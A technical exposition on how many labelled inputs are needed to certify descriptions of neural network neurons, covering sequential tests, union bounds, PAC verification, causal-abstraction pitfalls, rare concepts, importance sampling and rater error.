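Suppose a checker plans a 299-input test with a 1% tolerance, but finds one mistake. They extend the test to 473 inputs, where one mistake is acceptable, then to 628 with two and 773 with three. By itself, each test would pass a description with a true error of 1% at most 5% of the time. But with four chances, that description passes at least one test about 11% of the time, and further extensions would raise this figure. The final interval looks the same as one from a test whose size was fixed in advance, so a reader can't detect the problem unless the checker reports the stopping rule.

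In a zero-failure test, the checker can safely stop at the first mistake and reject the description, because later inputs can't change the result. Rejecting a description that is wrong on 20% of inputs takes only five labels on average.

If the checker knows how many times they will look, they can divide δ between the looks. With four looks, each gets 1.25%, and getting a certificate at the first look takes 437 inputs without a mistake instead of 299.

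A sequential test lets the checker look at the results after every input. In one version, the checker keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each mistake divides it by ten. The checker issues a certificate if the product reaches 20. When the true error rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, and for higher error rates it is below 1, so the product does not grow on average for a bad description. Mandap and colleagues use this in a short proof. If the checker stops when the product reaches 20, the product's average value at stopping is still at most 1, so the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the test runs.

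This test needs 332 inputs if there are no mistakes, 587 if there is one and 842 if there are two. The checker uses 33 extra inputs in the best case, but can continue after a mistake without invalidating the result. The multipliers come from comparing an error rate of 0.1% with one of 1%, as in the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald published in 1945.

For estimates, the equivalent is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every input such that all the intervals contain the true value together with probability at least 1 − δ. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive several. Adapted to error rates, their simplest formula gives a margin of

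±0.85·√((ln ln(2n) + 0.72·ln(10.4/δ))/n).

At 95% confidence, this bound needs about 1,720 inputs to reach ±5 points, compared with 738 for Hoeffding's formula with a fixed n. Howard and colleagues also have tighter versions, whose intervals stay less than twice as wide as the normal approximation's over a very large range of sample sizes. Width shrinks as 1/√n, so an interval twice as wide can require four times as many inputs to reach the same margin. The methods in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) give narrower intervals when the results vary little, so they suit descriptions that are nearly always right.

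*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies confidence sequences to benchmark tests, where an evaluator wants to stop asking questions once the score is accurate enough. A checker with a fixed budget of 1,000 labels gains nothing from confidence sequences and should use the exact interval.

### What the formulas leave out

None of these formulas depends on the size of the network. For a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence, a description of a neuron must be right on all 299 inputs tested, whether the neuron is in a small model or a trillion-parameter one. The formulas use only whether the description was right on each input, so it doesn't matter how complicated the computation behind the neuron's activation is. Each input does take more compute to run through the larger model.

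The number of inputs needed also doesn't depend on how many descriptions were possible. Langford's results don't depend on the set of rules a classifier came from, and they hold equally for a three-word description and a page of conditions. They require a fresh audit set, so they don't cover a description picked as the best of many on the same inputs.

For scores that use only some of the inputs, such as precision and recall, n counts only those inputs.

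## How the number grows when the description was picked from many

It takes 738 inputs to measure the accuracy of a description fixed in advance to within ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence. But researchers usually compare a neuron with hundreds or thousands of concepts, or ask a language model to suggest a description after reading examples, and then report whatever fits best. If they measure that description's accuracy on the same inputs they used to pick it, 738 are no longer enough.

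### Why the winner's score is too high

A score on a sample is the true score plus some luck. When a researcher ranks many candidates by their sample scores, the one at the top tends to have been lucky, and that luck will not carry over to new inputs.

In the extreme case, a description scores well by luck alone. Suppose there are 20 passages, ten of which activate the neuron, and 1,000 descriptions that have nothing to do with it. Each description has a one-half chance of being right on any passage. The chance that a given description gets 17 or more passages right is only about 1 in 776, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 72% if their guesses are independent. A researcher who picked the best one would then report an accuracy of at least 85% for a description whose true accuracy is 50%.

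The *Sparse Transformer* study avoided this problem by testing one description per neuron on held-out passages. Its average accuracy would mean very little if the researchers had kept the best of 1,000 descriptions for each neuron.

Larger samples reduce the problem slowly. With 1,000 passages instead of 20, the best of the 1,000 useless descriptions would still score about 55% on average.

### A margin that covers every candidate

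Yan and colleagues treat the search for a description as machine learning in reverse. The researcher searches a candidate set C for the concept that best matches a fixed neuron, whereas a training algorithm searches for a network that matches a fixed concept. This lets them apply the theory of how well a trained classifier will do on new data.

Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that C is finite and the inputs are independent draws from D. For one concept fixed in advance, let r(δ) be a margin such that the sample score misses the true score by more than r(δ) with probability at most δ. For accuracy, Hoeffding's inequality gives r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

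|sample score of c − true score of c| ≤ r(δ/|C|) for every c in C at once.

The proof uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Each candidate misses by more than r(δ/|C|) with probability at most δ/|C|, and there are |C| candidates, so the probability that any of them does is at most δ. If no candidate misses by more than the margin, the winner doesn't either, whichever one it is. For accuracy, the number of inputs becomes

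n = ln(2|C|/δ)/(2ε²).

Corollary 3.2 compares the winner with the candidate that is truly best:

true score of the winner ≥ true score of the best − 2r(δ/|C|).

The chosen candidate can be worse than the best one by up to twice the margin, because both scores can be off. Suppose the margin is 0.05, so each candidate's sample score is within 0.05 of its true accuracy. The best candidate has a true accuracy of 0.95 but by chance scores 0.90. Another has a true accuracy just above 0.85 but scores just above 0.90, so it is chosen. Its true accuracy is almost 0.10 below the best. To guarantee a choice within 0.05 of the best, the checker has to halve the margin to 0.025, which takes four times as many inputs.

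The table gives the numbers at 95% confidence. The two lists are ones that Yan and colleagues use for image networks.

| Candidate set | Number of candidates | Winner's accuracy known to ±5 points | Winner within 5 points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed description | 1 | 738 | – |
| List of visual concepts | 1,198 | 2,156 | 8,622 |
| List of English words | 20,000 | 2,719 | 10,874 |
| Any ten-token phrase from a 50,000-token vocabulary | 50,000¹⁰ | 22,378 | 89,510 |

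The number of inputs grows only with the logarithm of |C|, the number of candidate descriptions. For the ±5-point guarantee, doubling the list of candidates adds about 139 inputs, however long the list already is. An extra token in the phrase makes the list 50,000 times longer and adds about 2,164 inputs.

The number of concept labels grows much faster, because each candidate needs its own label for every passage. Labelling 2,719 passages for each of 20,000 candidate words would take about 54 million judgements and cost about $2,700 for one neuron in Paulo and colleagues' cheaper set-up.

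If the winner makes no mistakes, the union bound combines with the zero-failure test. The probability that some candidate with an error above ε makes no mistakes on n inputs is at most |C|(1 − ε)^n. For a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence, the test needs 1,284 inputs for the word list and 11,064 for the ten-token phrases, compared with 299 for one fixed description.

Yan and colleagues checked the theory in a simulation with 1,000 candidate concepts. The neuron fired on 5% of inputs, each concept's frequency was between one in 10,000 and one in ten, and its overlap with the neuron's firing was random. They picked the concept with the highest sample score and measured how far its true score fell below the best candidate's. They repeated this 1,000 times and recorded the shortfall that 95% of runs stayed within. This shortfall shrank roughly as 1/√n, as the theory predicts.

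The shortfall was smallest for accuracy, followed by AUROC. This is a weak reason to use accuracy, because picking the wrong rare concept barely lowers the score.

The theorem can overstate the number of inputs needed. "Chess" and "chess openings" are right and wrong on many of the same passages, so considering both adds little risk over considering one, but the union bound adds their risks as if they didn't overlap. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores such relations between concepts.

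### Counting the candidates

The candidate set must include every description the researcher could have ended up with, even those nobody wrote down. Suppose GPT-4 reads 20 top-activating passages and writes one phrase. With different passages, it would have written a different one. If the researcher then scores the phrase on the same 20 passages, the candidate set is every phrase GPT-4 might have written, and the last row of the table is more accurate than the first.

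Choices other than the description also increase the number of candidates. A researcher who tries five firing thresholds and reports the best one has five times as many candidates, and needs about 322 more inputs for a margin of ±5 points.

### Infinite candidate sets

Some candidate sets are infinite, such as the descriptions "fires when at least a share t of the words are chess terms", where t can be any number from 0 to 1. The union bound gives no finite number of inputs for such a set. But on any sample, most values of t lead to the same predictions as some other value, so the number of inputs needed depends on how many different patterns of predictions the set can produce.

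The usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. There are 2^k ways to mark each of k inputs "fires" or "silent". The candidate set shatters the k inputs if it contains a description for every one of these patterns. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that the set can shatter.

The chess-term rule has a VC dimension of 1. It can predict either "fires" or "silent" for a single passage containing some chess terms, depending on t. But given two passages, no t makes the rule predict "fires" for the one with fewer chess terms and "silent" for the one with more. A rule that compares a weighted sum of 100 word counts with a cutoff has a VC dimension of 101.

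Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, restate the classical theorem. Estimating the error of every candidate to within ε takes a number of inputs proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

and finding a candidate within ε of the best from random inputs takes the same order. The VC dimension replaces ln|C|. For a finite set it is at most log₂|C|, because shattering k inputs takes at least 2^k different descriptions. The list of 20,000 words therefore has a VC dimension of at most 14. The theorem does not give the constant of proportionality, so Hoeffding's formula is more useful for planning when the set is finite.

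If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of inputs is enough. For example, if a description may be any list of exact passages on which the neuron fires, some list always fits the sample perfectly but gives no information about other passages. But a rich set of candidates can still require only a manageable number of inputs. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) point out in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that even for all logical circuits up to a polynomial size, a polynomial number of samples is enough to estimate how often each one outputs 1.

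### Charging long descriptions more

Yan and colleagues give every candidate an equal share of δ, but the union bound only requires the shares to add up to at most δ. A checker can give short descriptions larger shares, which lowers the number of inputs needed to check those descriptions.

For example, take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Reserve δ/2 for all one-token phrases, δ/4 for all two-token phrases, and in general δ/2^k for phrases of k tokens, and divide each amount equally among the phrases of that length. The total is at most δ, even with no limit on length. A winning phrase of k tokens then needs

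n = (ln(2/δ) + k·ln(100,000))/(2ε²).

For ±5 points at 95% confidence, a one-token description needs 3,041 inputs, a three-token description 7,646 and a ten-token description 23,764. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among all ten-token phrases gave 22,378, so the longest descriptions now need slightly more inputs and the short ones far fewer.

This also gives a way to choose between a short description and a long one. With 5,000 inputs, the margin is 3.9 points for a one-token phrase and 10.9 points for a ten-token phrase. The longer phrase must score seven points higher on the sample to have the same guaranteed accuracy.

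Counting tokens is crude, because an ordinary ten-word phrase needs as many inputs as ten random words. A checker could instead base the shares on the probability that a language model assigns to each phrase without any information about the neuron. A phrase with a probability of one in a million would need 3,501 inputs, whatever its length. Learning theorists call such results Occam's razor bounds. They are valid only if the checker sets the shares before looking at the data.

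### A fresh audit set

A researcher can get by with far fewer inputs by searching for a description on one set, in any way they like, and then testing only the winner on a separate audit set. The description then counts as fixed in advance, so 738 inputs are again enough for ±5 points. This holds whether the description came from a list of 20 words, from 50,000¹⁰ possible phrases, or from a hunch, where nobody could count the candidates.

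Searching on 1,000 inputs and auditing on 738 takes 1,738 inputs in total, compared with 22,378 for a guarantee from the search data alone. The search can also use inputs that aren't random draws from D, such as top-activating passages, because the certificate does not depend on the search inputs. A bad search produces a bad description, which the audit will probably expose. For example, the useless description that got 17 of 20 passages right would get about half of the audit inputs wrong.

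The audit set stops being fresh once someone uses its results. Suppose a description fails and the researcher tries another on the same inputs. If they learn only that the first one failed, they could have listed every attempt beforehand, so the union bound applies with |C| equal to the number of attempts. Allowing ten attempts raises the zero-failure test from 299 inputs to 528. But if the researcher reads the mistakes and rewords the description to avoid them, the new wording needs a new audit set because the old inputs helped choose it.

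### Showing that nothing better exists

An audit measures how good the chosen description is, but it usually can't show that the description is the best one available. If an audit finds that "text about chess" is wrong on 15% of inputs, "text about board games" might be wrong on only 2%, or every short description of this neuron might be wrong on at least 14%. An error rate of 15% could therefore be very poor or very good compared with the alternatives. Goldwasser and colleagues make this point about classifiers, using the same 15% figure.

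Descriptions that are nearly always right are an exception. If a description's error is at most 1%, no other description can be better by more than one percentage point, because errors can't be negative. The problem arises for mediocre descriptions and for negative claims such as "no short phrase describes this neuron well". To support such a claim, a checker working alone has to estimate every candidate's error, so the number of inputs needed again depends on the size of the candidate set.

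Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a verifier could use fewer inputs with help from someone untrustworthy. They call this problem PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. A prover, such as the laboratory that did the search, proposes a description and answers the verifier's questions. The verifier draws some random inputs of its own, then accepts or rejects the description. If the prover is honest, the verifier must accept a description whose error is within ε of the lowest in the candidate set, with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of accepting a description worse than this must be at most δ when the prover is dishonest, however powerful it is.

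The chess-term rule shows how a prover can help. Suppose the laboratory points to two groups of passages, each making up 10% of D. In the first group, the neuron fires although fewer than 2% of the words are chess terms. In the second, it is silent although more than 5% are. A cutoff of 2% or higher gets the whole first group wrong, and a lower cutoff gets the whole second group wrong, so every cutoff has an error of at least 10%. The verifier only has to check how common the two groups are. When the candidate set is more complicated than a range of cutoffs, this takes far fewer inputs than estimating the error of every candidate.

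Goldwasser and colleagues extended this to rules made of d separate cutoffs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the verifier needs about √d inputs, while finding a good rule takes about d. Their guarantee was weaker than the standard one, because the accepted rule could have up to twice the best possible error, plus ε. Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, removed this factor of two and covered all rules that fire when the value lies in one of d intervals. Bun and colleagues then reduced the number of inputs for these rules to the order of √d/ε².

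In general, a prover can't reduce the number of inputs much further than this. Mutreja and Shafer proved that for every candidate set with VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labelled inputs. Their proof uses d inputs that the set can shatter. In one case the labels are fair coin tosses, and in the other each input's label is slightly biased in a direction the verifier doesn't know. An input that appears once looks like a coin toss in both cases, so the verifier can only tell them apart using repeated inputs, which start to appear after about √d draws. With d = 10,000, a prover could at best reduce the number of inputs by a factor of roughly 100, ignoring constants.

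Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a candidate set for which verifying takes as many inputs as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, if the verifier must accept a rule from the set. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, Bun and colleagues' verifier needs about k^(6/7) inputs for rules defined by k separate rectangles in a fixed number of dimensions, which is only a modest improvement on k.

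In these papers, a label is what is being predicted, which for a neuron is whether it fires. Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound allows random labels, but a network with fixed weights gives the same activation every time it processes the same input. If the verifier can also draw plenty of inputs without observing the neuron, a simpler protocol is possible.

The verifier observes the neuron on a few inputs, hides these among many others, and sends them all to the prover, who must report whether the neuron fires on each one. The prover doesn't know which answers the verifier can check, so it can't falsify many without a high risk of getting caught. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which the verifier needs (8/ε)·ln(2/δ) labelled inputs for any finite candidate set. With ε = δ = 0.05, this is 591, whether there are 1,000 candidates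 or 50,000¹⁰.

This could help an outside auditor with limited access to a company's model. It would not help much in an ordinary laboratory, where observing the neuron is easy and most of the work is in producing the concept labels. Someone still has to evaluate all the candidates on all the inputs. Gur and colleagues have the prover do this too and prove that it did the computation correctly, but the prover may then need an enormous amount of computing power. *Refereed Learning (2025)* also notes that most earlier work with untrusted helpers concerns verifying a particular learning or testing algorithm, not evaluating an opaque model that someone else has trained.

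### Hypotheses that can fit anything

A fresh audit set protects against a description that fits the search data by luck, but not against a hypothesis so flexible that it would fit any network. The second problem has come up in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

For instance, a researcher may think that a language model picks a verb by first working out whether the subject is plural. To look for the variable "plural or not" in a layer's activations, they use an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They then run the model on two sentences, replace the variable's value in one run with its value from the other, and convert the list back into activations. If the output changes as this algorithm predicts, the model passes the test. The interchange-intervention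 accuracy is the share of tests it passes.

The researcher usually trains the alignment map to make this accuracy as high as possible, so the candidate set contains every map they allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can rearrange them to match the algorithm.

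In experiments on working out who receives something in a sentence, alignment maps reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that couldn't do the task. More test inputs would not help, because the theorem guarantees a map that works on all of them. Nearly every network has some map that aligns it with the algorithm, so we learn nothing about a particular network from the fact that such a map exists.

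One response is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't apply to these, but they cite evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. They see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They also found that simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed, which suggests that a map's complexity is at least worth reporting.

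*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation (2025)* gives some support to the linear restriction. Researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained on artificial tasks, but the paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a variable with a causal role non-linearly. If such cases are rare, restricting the maps to linear ones loses little. The paper also notes that some neuroscientists consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

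*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) supports that worry by showing that linear maps can also make a network appear to use an algorithm that it doesn't use. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language model has an extra neuron that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and this direction into a single variable.

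Suppose the gender neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. The map defines the variable as the sum of the two values and leaves their difference unchanged. The sum is −3 for "The man next to the counter" and +1 for "The woman next to the counter". Putting the second sum into the first sentence raises both values by 2, so the verb direction goes from −1 to +1 and the model writes "are" instead of "is". The test therefore appears to show that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender for this.

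The researchers found such features in practice in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing intervention tests is necessary but not sufficient, even with rotations. Anyone who reports a high interchange-intervention accuracy should therefore also fit the same class of maps to an algorithm the network is known not to use, such as the gender rule, and report that accuracy too.

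## Rare concepts, and how to choose inputs for them

With a fixed description and a fresh audit set, 738 random inputs are enough to measure accuracy to within ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence. But accuracy is not very informative when the concept is rare. More informative scores use only certain kinds of input, and a checker who draws passages at random may need hundreds of thousands to find enough of them.

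### Effective sample size

A passage about cooking has no effect on the chess neuron's recall. Yan and colleagues treat the estimation of recall as a sampling process in which the checker draws inputs at random, discards those without the concept and calculates accuracy on the rest. The remaining inputs are independent draws from the chess passages in D. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to them, and the margin is

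√(ln(2/δ) / (2 × number of inputs with the concept)).

The effective sample size is the number of inputs that bear on the score, which for recall is the number of inputs with the concept. For precision it is the number of inputs on which the neuron fires, and for IoU the number that fire, have the concept, or both. (The paper's summary of these formulas prints shares of the sample where the counts belong, but its appendix gives the count for recall.)

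The table applies this to the chess neuron, which fires on 5% of passages, while 0.1% of passages are about chess.

| Score | Passages it uses | Share of all passages | Random passages for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All | 100% | 738 |
| Precision | Those on which the neuron fires | 5% | 14,800 |
| IoU | Those that fire or are about chess | 5.01% | 14,700 |
| Recall | Those about chess | 0.1% | 738,000 |

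Estimating AUROC also takes many inputs when a concept is rare. AUROC compares each chess passage with each passage on other topics, but 10,000 passages contain only about ten on chess, and comparing those ten with more of the others adds little information about chess. In the bound that Yan and colleagues use, the effective sample size is ρ(1 − ρ)n, where n is the number of inputs and ρ is the share of them with the concept. For ρ = 0.001 and a margin of ±5 points, the bound requires about 739,000 inputs, nearly the same number as for recall.

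Measuring IoU takes few inputs here only because the neuron fires so often. If a chess latent fires on 0.1% of passages, with 90% precision and 90% recall, only 0.11% of passages activate it or are about chess, and measuring IoU to within ±5 points takes about 671,000 random passages. Good descriptions of rare concepts therefore take many more inputs to check, and larger sparse autoencoders tend to have latents for rarer concepts.

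The checker doesn't need to know in advance how rare the concept is. Yan and colleagues suggest collecting data until the effective sample size is large enough. For recall, this doesn't cause the problem with early stopping, because the checker decides when to stop based on how many chess passages have turned up, not on whether the neuron fired on them.

Hoeffding's formula again overstates the number of inputs needed when a score is close to 0 or 1. If the neuron fires on 90% of the chess passages in the sample, an exact interval reaches ±5 points with about 200 chess passages, which takes about 200,000 random passages to collect. Showing only that recall is above 80% takes fewer. If the true recall is 90%, about 90 chess passages give the checker a four-in-five chance of showing this.

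### A simulated rare concept

Yan and colleagues compared how quickly the scores converge for an ordinary concept and a rare one. The ordinary concept is present in 5% of inputs, and the neuron fires on 60% of those. The rare concept is the chess example. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random datasets, estimated each score, and recorded the margin of error that 95% of the estimates fell within.

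Accuracy had the smallest error in both cases. For the ordinary concept, AUROC came next, and precision, recall and IoU were about equally good. For the rare concept, recall and AUROC were much worse than precision and IoU. Effective sample sizes explain most of these differences. Out of 10,000 inputs, recall uses about 500 for the ordinary concept but only ten for the rare one, while precision uses about 500 for both.

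The comparison makes precision look easier to estimate than it is, because it measures errors in absolute terms. With 10,000 passages, the estimate of the chess neuron's precision has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points, which is a third of the precision itself (1.8%). For recall, the standard deviation is 9.5 points, about a tenth of its value of 90%. Determining whether the neuron raises 50 or 100 false alarms for each correct one takes many more passages than the simulation suggests.

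Correlation, the score with the best support for ranking descriptions, has no equally simple formula. In a further simulation with a concept present in one input in 500, Yan and colleagues found that correlation's error shrank roughly as 1/√n, as did the error of the other scores they tried. They also tested neurons in the final layer of an image classifier, using each neuron's own class as the concept. Although each class made up only one image in a thousand, AUROC did much better than in the simulation. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because those neurons were trained to separate one class from the rest. An AUROC close to 1 varies little between samples, which the bound doesn't account for.

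### Why precision needs fewer labels than recall

The number of labels matters more than the number of passages. Running the network on 14,800 passages takes little compute, and the activations show where the neuron fires. To measure precision, the checker can label only a random 738 of the passages where the neuron fires. This costs about four cents with Paulo and colleagues' cheaper set-up, in which a language model judges 100 passages for half a cent.

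Recall has no such shortcut, because the checker doesn't know which passages are about chess until someone has labelled them. Labelling 738,000 passages would cost about $37 per description with the same language model, or nearly $3,000 with a single human rater paid 0.4 cents per judgement.

The hard part is finding missed cases, which are chess passages on which the neuron is silent. In the running example, these cases make up 0.01% of all passages, and the neuron is silent on 95% of all passages, so one silent passage in 9,500 is a missed case. A checker has to label about 28,500 silent passages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

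With fewer labels, the estimate of recall can be badly wrong. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals (2012)* deals with the same problem in document search, where a search retrieves only some of the relevant documents. If a sample of the unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, the estimated recall is exactly 100%. In the paper's example, this biases the estimate strongly upward.

In the chess example, a checker who labels 10,000 silent passages has a 35% chance of finding no missed cases and so estimating recall at 100%. A checker who finds none should report a lower limit on recall instead. With no missed cases in 10,000 labels, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three chess passages per 10,000 silent ones. If the checker knows the precision and firing rate well, this puts recall at 76% or higher.

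### Importance sampling

Random sampling is inefficient when most inputs are uninformative. Importance sampling draws informative inputs more often, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Oikarinen and colleagues used it to estimate the correlation between neurons' activations and human labels on images.

The correlation is an average over all inputs of the product

h(x) = ā(x) · c̄(x).

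Here ā(x) is the neuron's activation after subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and c̄(x) is the concept label standardized the same way. All the activations come from running the network, so only the labels cost money.

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing x under ordinary random sampling and q(x) its probability under some other rule. After drawing n inputs with q, the checker calculates

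estimate = (1/n) · Σ h(x)·p(x)/q(x).

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the correction weight. An input that is ten times as likely under q as under p gets a weight of one tenth, so the result is the same on average as when sampling from p. This holds for any q that can produce every input for which h(x) isn't zero.

The choice of q affects how much the estimate varies, and the variance is lowest when q(x) is proportional to |h(x)|·p(x). The variance of a single term is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The square of its average is the same for every q, so the best q is the one that minimizes the average of the square. That average can't be smaller than the square of the average of |h(x)|·p(x)/q(x), which is also the same for every q. The two are equal when |h(x)|·p(x)/q(x) is constant, which is the case when q(x) is proportional to |h(x)|·p(x).

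If we treat the chess neuron's activation as 0 or 1, nine in ten inputs drawn under this rule would be chess passages on which it fires. Each of these is about 1,000 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling and has a weight of about 0.001. A passage about something else, on which the neuron doesn't fire, is drawn about a twentieth as often as under random sampling and has a weight of about 19.

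The best rule can't be used directly because h(x) depends on labels the checker hasn't collected yet. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced those labels with guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. They added a small constant so that every image had some chance of being drawn. Running SigLIP on all the images took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the results can be reused for every neuron and description.

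The checker uses SigLIP's estimates only to choose which images the raters see. The raters label those images, and the checker uses the correction weights to estimate the average and standard deviation of the labels, as well as the correlation. Where no easily computed proxy exists, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest drawing inputs in proportion to ā(x)² plus a small constant. In their tests, this did worse than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling.

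### When the proxy misses cases

A poor proxy doesn't bias the estimate on average, but it can make a single study misleading. Suppose a proxy for chess misses one chess passage in ten, such as those containing only moves in chess notation. If the neuron activates on some of the missed passages, the checker will draw those about as rarely as under random sampling.

A study of 180 inputs has a 98% chance of including none of these passages, in which case its estimate of the correlation will be about 10% too low on average. Roughly one study in 60 does include such a passage. That passage has a weight of about 1, compared with about 0.001 for the other chess passages, so it alone can add nearly 0.8 to the estimate, when the true correlation is 0.12. (This calculation treats the averages and standard deviations as known.) The two kinds of error cancel out over many studies, but a checker who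 runs only one study can't tell which kind it contains.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, limits the weights by drawing a fifth of the inputs at random and the rest using SigLIP. Every input is then at least a fifth as likely to be drawn as under random sampling, so no weight can exceed 5. This makes a strict guarantee possible, because Hoeffding's inequality works for any quantity with known limits. But the number of inputs it requires grows with the square of the range, so a quantity between 0 and 5 needs 25 times as many as one between 0 and 1. In a study of 180 inputs, only about 36 are random draws, far too few to reveal a kind of chess passage that the proxy misses.

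Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, go further and update the sampling rule as labels come in. They had in mind tasks such as record linkage (finding entries in different databases that refer to the same person or thing), where there may be a million wrong pairs for every right one. For a fixed number of labels, their method had a lower average squared error than the alternatives they tested. They also prove a central limit theorem for it, which justifies the usual confidence intervals once the sample is large, though for rare concepts this can require more labels than the checker can collect.

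### What the savings are based on

Oikarinen and colleagues reported that importance sampling cut the number of inputs needed about 30-fold, and that a better way of combining ratings cut the number of ratings needed about fivefold. Together, these changes reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The $108,000 is what they calculated conventional methods would have cost for the same accuracy.

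The study covered 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, with descriptions from five methods, for a total of 1,000 neuron-description pairs. For each pair, two raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 90 images. Each batch of 15 images cost six cents per rater, so each pair cost 72 cents.

To measure the savings against a known answer, the researchers described neurons with categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and calculated the true correlation from its labels. They then estimated that correlation from small samples, both in simulations with artificial labelling mistakes and with real raters. The 2026 version repeated this with more neurons and found smaller savings.

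| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from importance sampling | About 30-fold | About 13-fold |
| Saving from combining ratings better | About 5-fold | About 3-fold |
| Test with real raters | 5 neurons, 300 inputs, 9 raters per input | 10 neurons, 600 inputs each, 9 raters per input |
| Measured rater error | 13% | About 23% |
| Main study, per description | 90 inputs, 2 raters | 180 inputs, 3 raters |
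| Cost of the main study | $720 | $2,160 |
| Estimated cost by conventional means | $108,000 | About $90,000 |

The later figures are more trustworthy because they come from twice as many neurons and twice as many inputs per neuron. A 40-fold saving is still large enough to let a university group run a study it couldn't otherwise afford.

Neither version guarantees an accurate estimate for any single description. The researchers chose the sample sizes by average error. In the 2025 version, they expected estimates to be off by an average of 12% to 16% of the true correlation, depending on how they combined the ratings, and some estimates will be much further off. This is accurate enough to compare methods over 100 neurons, where individual errors partly cancel out. Both studies also used concepts that SigLIP can often recognise in a picture. For a neuron that fires on sarcasm, or on a particular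 step in a proof, the proxy might be much worse and the reduction in sample size smaller.

### When raters make mistakes

If a rater is wrong on 13% of passages and checks a million random ones for a concept as rare as chess, the rater will mark about 130,000 wrongly and 870 correctly as containing it, or about 150 false positives for every true one. At the 23% error rate in the later study, the ratio is about 300 to 1.

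More data doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample only makes the wrong estimates more precise. If the checker took one such rater's marks as the truth, the neuron's measured recall would be about 5%, close to its firing rate on any passage, when its true recall is 90%. Its measured precision would be 14% instead of 1.8%, and its measured correlation with the concept would be 0.009 instead of 0.123.

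If the checker knows the error rate η, they can try to subtract the mistakes. When the rater marks a share s of the passages, the true share of chess passages is (s − η)/(1 − 2η). In this example s is 13.07%, and the formula returns the correct 0.1%. But nobody knows a rater's error rate precisely enough to rely on this correction. A checker who believes η is 12.9% instead of 13% gets 0.23%, more than twice the true figure.

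Taking the majority view of several raters helps, but slowly. If nine raters make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on about 0.3% of passages, and false positives still outnumber true positives by three to one. Real raters tend to confuse the same things, so their majority is wrong more often than this.

Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem either. The raters see more passages that are about chess, so fewer of their marks are wrong. But each wrong mark on an ordinary silent passage gets a large correction weight, about 19 in the chess example, so the estimated share of chess passages is again around 13% on average.

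The checker therefore needs both better sampling and better labels. In the simulation in *Beyond Top Activations*, reaching the same error as with both took 25 times as many ratings with better labels alone, and 40 times as many with neither.

### Combining ratings with Bayes' rule

Both versions of the study combine the ratings with Bayes' rule. The label becomes the probability that the concept is present, given the ratings and a prior probability set before anyone looked. If each rater is wrong with probability η, then

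odds after the ratings = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes votes − no votes).

With η = 0.13, each yes vote multiplies the odds by about 6.7 and each no vote divides them by the same amount. The table shows how much the result for two raters depends on the prior.

| Prior probability | Both say yes | One yes, one no | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 31% | 1% | 0.02% |
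| 50% | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 90% | 17% |

A random passage has a 0.1% prior chance of being about a concept as rare as chess. A majority vote would count a passage with two yes votes as chess, even though there is still a 96% chance that it is about something else.

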